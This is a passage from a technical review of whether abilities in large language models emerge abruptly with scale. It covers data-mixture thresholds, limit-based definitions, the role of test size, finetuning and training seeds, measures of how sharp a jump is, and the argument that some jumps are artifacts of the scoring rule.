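The transition is at 1.0 in every column, but someone who saw only the scores on five-concept questions would put the threshold between 1.1 and 1.5 and think that nothing had happened before then. Benchmark scores can therefore stay flat after a transition has taken place, and they stay flat for longer on harder questions.

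Percolation is difficult to apply to a real model. To explain GPT-3's ability to add, a researcher would have to say which concepts are involved, detect the links between them, and show how the number of links grows with scale. Without that evidence, percolation fits any curve that starts flat and then rises steeply.

### Thresholds in model size and data mixture

Thresholds are easier to study when researchers control what a network learns. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025) invented hundreds of thousands of people and generated a short biography of each, with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer chosen at random. They mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and trained networks of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. They tested each network by giving it the start of a sentence, such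 as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checking whether its completion was exactly right.

Earlier studies had found that networks trained only on material of this kind store a number of facts proportional to their size. But with web text mixed in at a fixed ratio, small networks memorised almost none of 320,000 biographies, and above a certain size accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. The rise began at a smaller network size when biographies made up more of the text.

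Varying the share of biographies in the text at a fixed network size also revealed a threshold. A 70-million-parameter network scored near zero at shares of 10% to 25% and improved steadily once the share passed 30%. With a larger set of 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter network stayed near zero at shares up to 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

To test whether the networks had seen each biography too few times, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter network for 16 times as long on a mixture with 20% biographies. By the end it had seen each one about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. They also measured how much training the network needed to reach 40% accuracy, and fitted formulas to the results for mixtures with at least 30% biographies. With 25% biographies, the network needed more than twice as long as even an exponential formula predicted.

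Gu and colleagues report that the threshold also appears in the loss on held-out text, a continuous measure, so exact matching did not create it either. They also replaced every page mentioning "slope" in a collection of mathematical web pages with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. The networks showed similar thresholds on 1,000 new questions, so the effect is not limited to memorising facts.

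Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by comparing a network to someone packing a knapsack. A network can store only so much information, and training to minimise the loss favours whatever lowers it most per unit of capacity. A simplified version of their argument shows how this produces a threshold. Let r be the share of biographies in the text. Suppose that the loss on web text falls as A·m^(−α) when the network devotes capacity m to it, while each unit of capacity spent on biographies lowers their loss by a fixed amount b until the network has stored them all. One more unit of capacity then reduces the total loss by

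- (1 − r)·α·A·m^(−α−1) if it goes to web text
- r·b if it goes to biographies

The gain from web text is large at first and shrinks as the network learns more of it, while the gain from biographies is constant. A small network should therefore spend all its capacity on web text. Biographies become worth storing once the total capacity M is large enough for the two gains to be equal:

r/(1 − r) = (αA/b)·M^(−(α+1))

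The critical share thus follows a power law in the size of the network, at least when the share is small. Gu and colleagues derive such a relationship and report that it held for both the invented biographies and real knowledge from Wikipedia. By the same argument, if b is too small because each fact is rare, a developer can train on a random subset of the facts so that each appears more often. Networks trained this way memorised significantly more biographies.

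Gu and colleagues say that the best allocation of capacity "can change discontinuously". In the simplified version, the allocation changes continuously and only its rate of change jumps. Beyond the threshold, every extra unit of capacity goes to biographies, so the number stored rises linearly from zero, with a corner at the threshold like the one in the random graph. This would still look like a jump on a scaling curve if the biographies needed little capacity compared with the web text, because a network slightly above the threshold could store them all.

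This is the clearest experimental case for thresholds in language models, though the training mixtures were unusual. In the training text of OLMo 2, a recent family of models, less than 5% of tokens come from knowledge-dense sources and less than 0.1% come from Wikipedia. Most of the experiments used shares of 10% to 45%. The biographies are also independent of one another and of the web text, so learning one does not help the model learn anything else. Real abilities such as arithmetic probably rely on some of the same mechanisms as other skills, which could lower a threshold or make it less sharp.

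### Defining emergence through a limit

Three works from 2026 define emergence mathematically, by asking what happens to a series of models as they grow without bound.

Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, treat a model's performance as a function of the amount of data and the numbers of parameters and training steps. They say that intelligence emerges only if performance approaches a definite limit as all three go to infinity, and that emergent abilities are the behaviour at that limit. Roughly, for the limit to exist, the later of the network's repeated blocks must not increase the distance between any two inputs and must quickly converge to a fixed operation. By this test, models built like GPT-2 show emergence, but those built like GPT-1 do not.

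The definition distinguishes between network designs, but not between abilities that improve steadily and those that jump. A score that climbs steadily, as GPT-3's did on trivia, can have a limit, and so can one that stays flat and then rises sharply. Shu and colleagues derive a power law for how performance approaches its limit as models grow, and such a curve has no threshold.

Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, combine a limit with an observation threshold. They consider the confidence, a probability between 0 and 1, that a model attaches to a statement. If confidence approaches 1 as models grow, the ability becomes visible when it passes a chosen level τ. Suppose that at scale s confidence falls short of 1 by at most a·s^(−α), where a and α are constants. It must then have passed τ by the time the scale reaches

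s = (a/(1 − τ))^(1/α)

If α is 0.5, raising τ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this scale 100 times as large. Requiring k separate parts of an answer to be right multiplies the scale by k^(1/α), which is 16 for four parts at the same α. Confidence improves gradually, and the location of the apparent jump depends partly on the tester's choices, as it did for the examiner who marked random graphs.

Alpay and Alakkad also tested a panel of current language models. On a task with several parts, exact-match scores stayed near zero until one system succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly. Only one system crossed the threshold, so the result illustrates the theory but barely tests the formula for the scale at which the crossing occurs.

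*From Approximation to Emergence* gives the definition closest to a phase transition in physics. It requires a researcher to name a sequence of models, a distribution of questions and a scoring rule. The average score is then A_s(λ), where s says which model in the sequence is being tested and λ describes the condition of the task. An ability is a candidate for emergence if each model's curve is smooth in λ, but the curves approach a limit that changes sharply near some critical value. For example, the curve

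A_s(λ) = 1/(1 + exp(−s(λ − 1)))

is smooth for every s. Its rise from 10% to 90% takes up a range of 0.44 when s is 10 and 0.044 when s is 100, and in the limit it becomes a step at λ = 1.

Unlike a scaling curve, this separates the size of the system from the control parameter, as physicists do. In one of the book's examples, a theory of in-context learning in a simplified Transformer, the prompt length and the number of different training tasks both go to infinity in fixed proportion to the dimension of the problem. The control parameter is the ratio of tasks to dimension. When it is low, the network memorises its training tasks, and when it is high, the network can solve new ones from the examples in its prompt.

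GPT-3's addition ability does not obviously fit the definition. If λ is the number of digits, accuracy drops as λ increases, but the drop occurs at a higher λ in larger models. The definition requires a critical value that stays fixed while the curve around it sharpens, so a researcher would first have to find a way to rescale the λ axis.

The knapsack argument allows such a rescaling. Let λ be the odds r/(1 − r) divided by the critical odds for a network of that size, so that the threshold is always at λ = 1. Suppose α is 0.076, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for parameters. If the biographies would fill 10% of a network's capacity, it stores none of them at λ = 1 and all of them by λ = 1.12. In a network ten times as large, the same biographies would fill 1% of capacity, and it stores all of them by λ = 1.011. As networks grow, the curve approaches a step. Even in finite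 networks, the curve has sharp corners where the rise starts and ends, because the simplified learner allocates its capacity perfectly. A trained network would presumably round them off.

The GPT-3 results cannot show whether three-digit addition behaves the same way, because Brown and colleagues varied the size of the network but not the training text. To find out, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on texts with different amounts of arithmetic, and see whether accuracy rises over a narrower range of those amounts as the models grow.

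## When is an ability absent from a small model?

Wei and colleagues' definition requires only a judgement that smaller models lack an ability, not a limit or critical point. That judgement depends on how many questions the test contains, how the tester gets answers out of a model, which smaller models the tester includes, and which training run produced them.

### The size of the test

Suppose a small model can solve 0.5% of problems. On a test of 100 problems, it will score zero with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. On 1,000 problems, the probability falls to 0.7%. A score of zero therefore only puts an upper limit on the model's true success rate. If the model fails all n problems, that limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 problems and 0.15% for 2,000.

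Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 2,000 sums, which was enough to detect quite weak abilities. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, for example, solved 18. On a test of 100 sums, a model with that success rate would score zero about 40% of the time, and the tester would then probably record the ability as absent. The smallest GPT-3 solved three of the 2,000, which is weak evidence of ability because blind guessing would get three or more right about 8% of the time.

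On multiple-choice tests, small abilities are hard to distinguish from guessing. With four options and 100 questions, guessing gives an expected score of 25%, with a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points either way, so a score of 30% is weak evidence of ability. Narrowing the margin to 3 points takes about 800 questions.

Even with a larger test, someone has to decide what success rate counts as having the ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 models on APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. Snell and colleagues classed all three results as about random. But a random string of characters is hardly ever a working program, so the models could arguably program a little,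 though not well enough to be useful.

The chance level can also be debatable. Answers to the math word problems in GSM8K are numbers, so a random guess is almost never right, yet always giving the most common answer from the training problems scores 2.6%. Snell and colleagues located the start of an ability by fitting a flat line joined to a rising one:

score = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's loss, B is the floor, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. A model whose loss is above E lacks the ability. Snell and colleagues fitted this curve to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. According to the fit, three checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model had already passed the threshold E for GSM8K, although they scored under 3%. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that without the larger models' scores, they would have put these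 checkpoints on the flat part of the curve.

### Prompting or finetuning

The same experiment shows how much the answer depends on elicitation, the method used to get a model to show what it can do. Snell and colleagues tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of openly released models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on MMLU, GSM8K and two other benchmarks. With few-shot prompting, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed at or near the floor on all four benchmarks throughout training, while the two larger models rose above it by the end of training.

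They then finetuned the checkpoints on some problems from each benchmark and tested them on others. The curves kept their shape, but the rise began at a higher loss, and so in weaker models. With more finetuning data, it began at a still higher loss. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, finetuning on all the data moved the threshold past the weakest checkpoint, so every model in the set had the ability.

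Snell and colleagues left open whether the small models had been able to do these tasks all along, but they tried other ways of moving the threshold on MMLU. Showing a model five solved examples instead of none made no real difference, and neither did training an artificial prefix to put before the prompt. A rank-1 LoRA update, a restricted kind of finetuning, worked about as well as full finetuning. It changes a weight matrix using one column of numbers and one row, so a matrix with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns gets 6,000 adjustable numbers instead of 9 million.

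The success of such a small update suggests that much of the ability was already there. However, 6,000 numbers for each of many matrices could still hold a lot of new information. Because MMLU has no proper training set, Snell and colleagues finetuned on its test questions and evaluated on its validation questions, so the finetuning could also have taught some of the subject matter.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed a way to tell eliciting an ability from teaching one. They point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before finetuning, and that both can lead to better scores afterwards. Their measure is the amount of useful information that a model absorbs during finetuning:

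EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_final)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example i just before it learns from that example, L_final is the finished model's average loss on new examples, and the sum runs over the training set.

Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, for a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both finish at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. The first model reaches 0.1 after ten examples, so its total excess loss above that final level is about 10 × 0.9, or 9 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000, so its excess averages 0.45 bits per example and totals 450 bits. The first model therefore needed much less information from the examples to make the same improvement. To show that training elicited an existing ability, a model must improve a great deal as well as have a low total, because a model trained on random labels also has a low total but learns almost nothing.

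Donoway and colleagues develop the measure with proofs and toy models. *Bits That Count* applies it to language models and reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large share of a model's best elicited performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully finetuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text. That could hardly contain a new skill, so where the most performance was recovered, the model must already have had most of what it needed.

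Other abilities are partly present. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small networks on Wikipedia text and tested whether they could identify who did what to whom. For example, a network given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?" had to pick out "the dog". Scores from 0 to 100 measured how well the chosen words overlapped with the correct ones.

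The largest network, with 57 million parameters, scored 65.8 after full finetuning. When Griffiths and Musolesi froze its main layers and trained little more than a simple readout, it scored 44.7. A network with random, untrained layers scored 26.1 under the same procedure. Pretraining therefore accounted for 47% of the improvement over the untrained network, and finetuning for the rest. In the smallest network, pretraining accounted for 60%. Both percentages are probably a little high, because the frozen networks could still adjust how they represented individual tokens.

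Wei and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by fixing the method. For tasks, they apply the term "emergent" to "the ability to perform a task via few-shot prompting". Finetuning a small model until it succeeds does not contradict their claim, because the original model still fails when prompted. But in some cases it is wrong to read "not present" as meaning that the small model has learned nothing relevant to the task. That reading is risky when the ability is dangerous, because people with limited resources may be able to elicit a latent ability, as Donoway and colleagues note.

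### Smaller than which models?

The smaller PaLM model, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. It had also used slightly less training compute than GPT-3. If "smaller models" means all smaller models, whoever made them, these 14 abilities do not fit the definition, because a smaller model has them and larger ones lack them. The scale-based definition therefore works only within a family of models built and trained the same way.

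Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have done better because its training text was of higher quality, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, or because it split numbers into single digits. Nobody tested these explanations separately, because that would have meant training many large models. For question answering in Persian, Wei and colleagues concluded that a model needed both PaLM's training text and 62 billion parameters.

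Later small models have also matched older large ones. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU. Yet Snell and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA beat chance by the end of its training. The original 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in 2024, evidently did too.

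Whether these models count as smaller depends on the measure of scale. The earliest OpenLLaMA checkpoint to beat chance on MMLU had used about 5 × 10²² training operations. This is about five times the compute of the older models that failed and between a sixth and a tenth of the compute of those that succeeded. Neither GPT-3 nor Gopher has a model between those two levels, so OpenLLaMA is consistent with the older results when performance is plotted against compute, though not when it is plotted against parameters.

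Developers now commonly train small models on much more text than they used to. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²² operations, seven times as many as training the GPT-3 model of nearly the same size.

Better training text can also lower the threshold at which an ability appears. The first and second versions of OpenLLaMA differ mainly in their training data. Snell and colleagues measured the loss of both on the same held-out web text and found that MMLU scores began to rise at a loss of 2.23 in the first version and 2.32 in the second. The second version therefore acquired the ability while it was still worse at predicting text than the first version had been. The two losses are only roughly comparable, because the versions split text into tokens differently.

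### Another seed, another answer

Scaling curves usually have one model at each size. Repeating a training run with a different seed produces different weights, and some abilities vary between runs far more than the loss does. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter network five times. The standard deviation of the loss across the five runs was 0.02 or less on eight of nine collections of ordinary text, but 0.43 on the social science questions in MMLU.

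In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small Transformers on addition from 200 seeds at each size, and on counting from 250 seeds, to see the full spread of outcomes. They trained the addition networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that largely solved the longer sums and one that largely failed.

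The most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success as the networks grew. The share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs, except for a sudden change between two and three layers. A researcher who trains one network at each size can therefore see a jump in performance even when the odds of success changed only moderately.

For example, suppose a quarter of runs succeed at a small size and three quarters at a larger one. With one run at each size, there is a 56% chance that only the larger network succeeds, a 19% chance that both fail, a 19% chance that both succeed, and a 6% chance that only the smaller network succeeds.

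Some failures were not due to luck. On the counting task, single-layer networks of any width never succeeded on sequences longer than those in training, although they were nearly perfect on the training lengths. When all 250 runs at a given size fail, the true success rate is very unlikely to exceed about 1%. With two layers, three quarters of the runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues call the smallest size at which success is possible the minimum capacity for a task, and it can be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

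Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so they approximated it with Qwen2.5. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a pretrained model with random values, then continued training the whole network on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, some copies scored near 0% and the rest scored 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with 10%.

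They checked the split at 10% with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. The result was significant (p < 0.001). They ran the test on the loss for the MMLU answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the clusters. The copies' loss on their training text, by contrast, had a single smooth peak.

Partial reinitialisation is a poor substitute for training from scratch. All 80 copies inherited the same earlier layers, and with them most of what the original model had learned. They differed mainly in whether they relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions after the damage, and the extra training was too limited to restore the original MMLU scores. The experiment therefore can't show that 80 independently trained Qwen models would split in the same way. The evidence for the larger model may also be weaker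 than it looks, because the main text gives 80 runs per mixture but the appendix appears to give 20. If each run had a 10% chance of failing, all 20 would still succeed 12% of the time.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoided the problem of shared layers by using Pythia, a family of models trained from scratch on ordinary text, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while all ten succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. The networks learned the attention patterns they needed at random times, so whether a model has the ability can also depend on when its developers stop training. The task was very simple, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a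 failure rate of up to about a quarter.

If these results carry over to larger models, the presence of an ability at a given scale has to be described as the probability that a training run with a given recipe produces a model that passes a given test. An ability is clearly absent at sizes where this probability is close to zero and clearly present where it is close to one. At sizes in between, some training runs produce a model with the ability and others don't.

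The probability that a run succeeds does not always rise steadily with width. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over a range of widths before rising again. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

For each ability in Wei and colleagues' table, the probability that a training run produces a model with that ability is unknown. Estimating a probability near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 training runs, and OpenAI's published results for GPT-3 include only one model with 175 billion parameters.

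## How is the sharpness of a jump measured?

Readers usually judge by eye whether a scaling curve jumps. The researchers who built BIG-Bench proposed two indicators that replace this judgement with a number, and the appendix to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* restates them. Take one task and one model family, put the models in order of size, and call the difference between each score and the next a step. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Then

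linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

One huge step raises the mean much more than the median. If all steps are equal, both indicators equal the number of steps. If nearly all of the rise happens in one step, linearity falls towards the square root of the number of steps, while breakthroughness can grow without limit.

The scores of the eight GPT-3 models, which have seven steps between them, give these results:

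| Task | Highest minus lowest score | Median step | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.2 points | 9.3 points | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 80.25 points | 0.25 points | 2.9 | 321 |

The indicators match how the curves look. TriviaQA's linearity is close to 7, the value for a straight line, and addition's is close to √7 (about 2.6), the minimum for a steady or sudden rise.

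### Which models were in the test

In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reused the breakthroughness formula as an "emergence score". According to Berti and colleagues, the paper required a score above 100 before calling a result emergent, which they find too strict. They give the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median step is 10 and the range is 85. Dividing the range by the median step gives an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

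The score also depends on which models the researchers tested. Adding two smaller models that also score 5% changes the steps to 0, 0, 5, 10 and 70. The median drops to 5 and the emergence score doubles to 17, although the four original models are unchanged. With two more models at 5%, the median step is zero, so the formula divides by zero.

GPT-3 shows the same effect. Addition has an emergence score of 321 across all eight models, but only 10.6 across the four largest, where the median step is 7.5 points. A researcher who started at 2.7 billion parameters would have found no emergence by the rule of 100.

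Accuracy cannot vary by more than 100 points, so an emergence score above 100 requires a median step of less than one point. The threshold therefore mostly tests how flat the flat part of the curve is, where the steps consist largely of noise. GPT-3's median step of 0.25 points on addition amounts to five sums out of 2,000. If it had been 16 sums, the emergence score would have been about 100. The choice of seed also adds noise. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found high breakthroughness with one seed and high linearity with another on the same counting task.

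The formula also uses the models' sizes only to put them in order, so a rise in performance between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters counts the same as an equal rise between 13 billion and 14 billion.

### Logarithmic axes

How sharp a jump looks on a plot depends a good deal on how the models are spaced along the horizontal axis. Scaling curves normally use a logarithmic axis, on which each doubling of model size takes up the same width. A score that rises by a fixed amount per parameter therefore looks flat at first and then turns sharply upwards.

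GPT-3's addition scores are surprisingly close to a straight line when plotted against parameter count. A line from zero to the largest model's 80.4% rises 0.46 points per billion parameters. It predicts 3.1% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.9%, and 6.0% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 8.4%. The other models are within half a point of the line. This is weak evidence of steady improvement because there are no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters to test the line, but the sharp upturn on the logarithmic plot is no better evidence of a sudden improvement.

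In reply to critics of the logarithmic axis, Wei replotted an arithmetic benchmark on a linear axis and still saw a spike between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. He also argued that a logarithmic axis matches how developers work, since they multiply the size of their models. Successive PaLM models, for example, differ in size by a factor of about eight. This is a good reason to use the axis, but "sharp" then means a rise within a few doublings, which can still span a very large number of parameters.

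The choice of vertical axis can also hide a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on a logarithmic scale to show that small models were above chance and improved smoothly. Berti and colleagues object that a rise from 10% to nearly 100% takes up about the same space on that scale as a rise from 0.1% to 1%, so a large jump in usefulness can look like steady improvement.

### How exact match steepens a curve

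A scoring rule can also turn a gradual improvement into a steep one. Suppose an answer is five tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent. Exact match gives credit only if all five are right, which happens with probability

p × p × p × p × p = p⁵

The table compares this with the average number of wrong tokens, which falls in a straight line as p rises.

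| Probability that each token is right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

When per-token accuracy is near 50%, one more percentage point adds about 0.3 points to the exact-match score. Near 90%, it adds about 3.3 points. The curve is continuous, but a researcher who tested only the models at 50% and 95% would see the score go from about 3% to 77%.

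Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. A missed carry, for example, can spoil several digits at once. If a model got each sum entirely right or entirely wrong, exact match would equal p and the scoring rule would cause no distortion. At p = 50%, the score could be anywhere from 3% to 50%, depending on how the errors cluster.

BIG-Bench's Multiple Choice Grade is discontinuous. A model earns 1 on a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% changes the grade from 0 to 1, while the Brier score, the squared difference between 1 and that probability, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. But a benchmark averages over many questions, so its score rises gradually if they cross the halfway point at different model sizes. The whole benchmark jumps only if many questions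 cross at about the same size, and the scoring rule does not explain why they would.

### The mirage argument and its three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues use "emergent" for changes in ability that are both sharp and unpredictable, and they argue that many reported cases come from the scoring rule. The model's error rate per token falls smoothly with scale, but exact match or Multiple Choice Grade makes this improvement look like a jump. Testing small models on too few questions and testing too few large models add to that impression.

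"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether the jump depends on the metric, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters that OpenAI offered through its API. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits. The same outputs showed smooth improvement when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. With a larger test set, every model scored above chance even under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as expected if each token has the same independent probability of being correct.

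Their next test used published BIG-Bench results. At most five of the 39 scoring rules gave any emergence scores that suggested a jump. More than 92% of the tasks that Wei had labelled emergent by hand used Multiple Choice Grade or exact match. That figure would be more informative alongside the percentage of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two rules, since common rules will account for most jumps whatever the cause. For Google's LaMDA models, switching from Multiple Choice Grade to the Brier score removed the jumps. Berti and colleagues point out that this comparison covered three tasks, and that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had shown no jump before the switch.

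Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. The average error of small networks that compress and rebuild photographs fell smoothly, but an ability appeared to emerge when the researchers counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff. Networks that classify handwritten characters gave a similar result when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set right.

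The image experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that one produced any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues write that they do not claim "that large language models cannot display emergent abilities", only that some reported cases appear to be mirages. Their university's account (Stanford HAI, 2023) was less careful and opened by reporting that language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts".

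They also warn that some jumps may be chance findings, because researchers can search through many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family. They estimate about a million combinations, but their own rounded figures of 220 tasks, 40 rules and 10 families multiply to 88,000, and BIG-Bench does not apply every rule to every task. The smaller number weakens the warning but does not invalidate it.

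### Jumps that survive a change of scoring rule

Wei and colleagues still saw jumps under some partial-credit rules, including BLEU, which compares runs of one to four words with a reference answer. The BLEU jumps are weaker evidence than they appear because, as Schaeffer and colleagues show, BLEU is itself a steep rule. It multiplies the results for the four run lengths, so an answer with no matching four-word run scores zero, even if it is a perfect three-word answer. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation as emergence under a continuous measure, but that jump was also measured with BLEU.

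A bend in the loss is harder to dismiss than a jump in the score, because the loss has no threshold. On Wei and colleagues' written tasks, the loss bent downwards at the model size where the scores jumped. Wei later singled out transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss has a large kink. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) describes a similar change on six BIG-Bench tasks with high breakthroughness. In models with 30 billion and 175 billion parameters, the perplexity gap between right and wrong options began to widen at the point in training where accuracy began to rise sharply. On 12 tasks with high linearity, accuracy rose gradually.

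GPT-3's addition scores point the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate their argument with a model in which the per-token loss is a power law in the number of parameters N:

exact match = exp(−L · (N/c)^α)

Here L is the length of the answer, c is a constant, and α is negative. −ln(exact match) should therefore also follow a power law. For three-digit addition, it fell 28%, from 6.50 to 4.71, between the 125-million and 6.7-billion-parameter models, a fiftyfold increase in size. If that power law had continued, the largest model would have had an accuracy of 2.7%. It scored 80.4%, which means −ln(exact match) fell 95% over the remaining 26-fold increase in size.

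So exact match alone does not explain this jump if one power law has to cover the whole range. The loss on the sums must have started to fall much faster somewhere above 6.7 billion parameters. The calculation is rough, because the smallest model's figure rests on three correct answers and small models may have solved only the easiest sums. Schaeffer and colleagues also say their argument does not need this particular formula. They mention a proposal by Caballero and colleagues that emergent abilities come from a real break in the power law, and accept that both explanations could be true of different abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* goes further than they do by reporting that the underlying measures "follow a smooth, predictable power law across scales".

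Other evidence comes from experiments that used continuous measures from the start. Berti and colleagues report that Du and colleagues tested three models of up to 32 billion parameters on two exam benchmarks, using the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice. By their account, the jumps persisted. Du and colleagues plotted the scores against the model's loss on general text, so the result concerns a threshold in loss, not size. The thresholds that Gu and colleagues found for memorising biographies also appeared in the loss.

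*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* used the loss on the worst token in each answer as a continuous counterpart of exact match. A single bad token gives an answer a poor score under both metrics, but the worst-token loss changes smoothly as that token improves. On addition, the networks still fell into separate successful and unsuccessful groups by this measure.

Some critics doubt whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 is wrong by 7,000 and an answer of 9725 is wrong by 1, but each needs one correction, assuming one token per digit. The objection is fair if the question is how close the number is. It is weaker if the question is how much of the procedure the model has learned, since someone who adds column by column and slips once has done most of the steps correctly in either case. A more serious problem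 is that a small model could reduce its edit distance without learning to add, by learning to give answers of the right length or to guess the first digit from the size of the numbers.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, shared Wei's doubt about forecasting. She told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when.

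### Thousands of models on one curve

All these disputes concern a few model families with three to thirteen sizes each. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Breaking Myths in LLM Scaling and Emergent Abilities*, instead looked for jumps across thousands of public models. They used two sets of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a website that ran the same benchmarks on models anyone could submit. One set covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and the other covered 4,569 models on six harder ones.

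One analysis used a generalised additive mixed model for each benchmark, a regression that fits a flexible smooth curve to the scores and allows for differences between architectures. Berti and colleagues report that none of the twelve curves had the canonical sharp transition. Scores rose and fell in waves or U-shapes. Gains levelled off at about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones, and scores then declined on three of the harder benchmarks. Sun and Wang call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

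The result is useful for predicting a public model's score from its size alone. It is much less useful for judging whether abilities jump within a family, because pooling families can hide jumps. If ten families each leapt from 0% to 80% at a different size, their average would climb in ten steps of 8 points and look gradual. Adjusting for architecture helps little if it only moves each family's curve up or down, because the families differ in the size at which they jump. The method also favours smooth curves because it penalises sharp bends.

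The mix of models makes this worse. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), an earlier version of the study, covers the same 1,186 models. Of these, 63% were finetuned versions of other models, only 13.5% were plain pretrained models, and more than half had Llama's architecture. Many of the points are therefore near-copies of one another rather than independent tests of the effect of size. Only 2% of the models, around 24, had between 35 billion and 80 billion parameters, yet several thresholds in Wei and colleagues' table are at 68 billion or above. The study also measures size only by parameter count, so differences in the amount of training text could produce a dip in the curve even if every family improved steadily.

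The leaderboard stopped accepting models in March 2025. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the leaderboard's creators considered it obsolete because its benchmarks did not test newer reasoning and agentic abilities. The study therefore does not show whether those abilities emerged gradually.

Pooling questions can mislead, just as pooling models can. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted benchmark questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again, while scores on hard questions fell before rising. At first the two trends cancelled out and the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply when scores on easy questions began to rise for the second time. The flat part of such a curve hides these changes, and an emergence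 score comes out high because it divides by the size of the small steps there.

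## Does a sharp jump have to be unpredictable?

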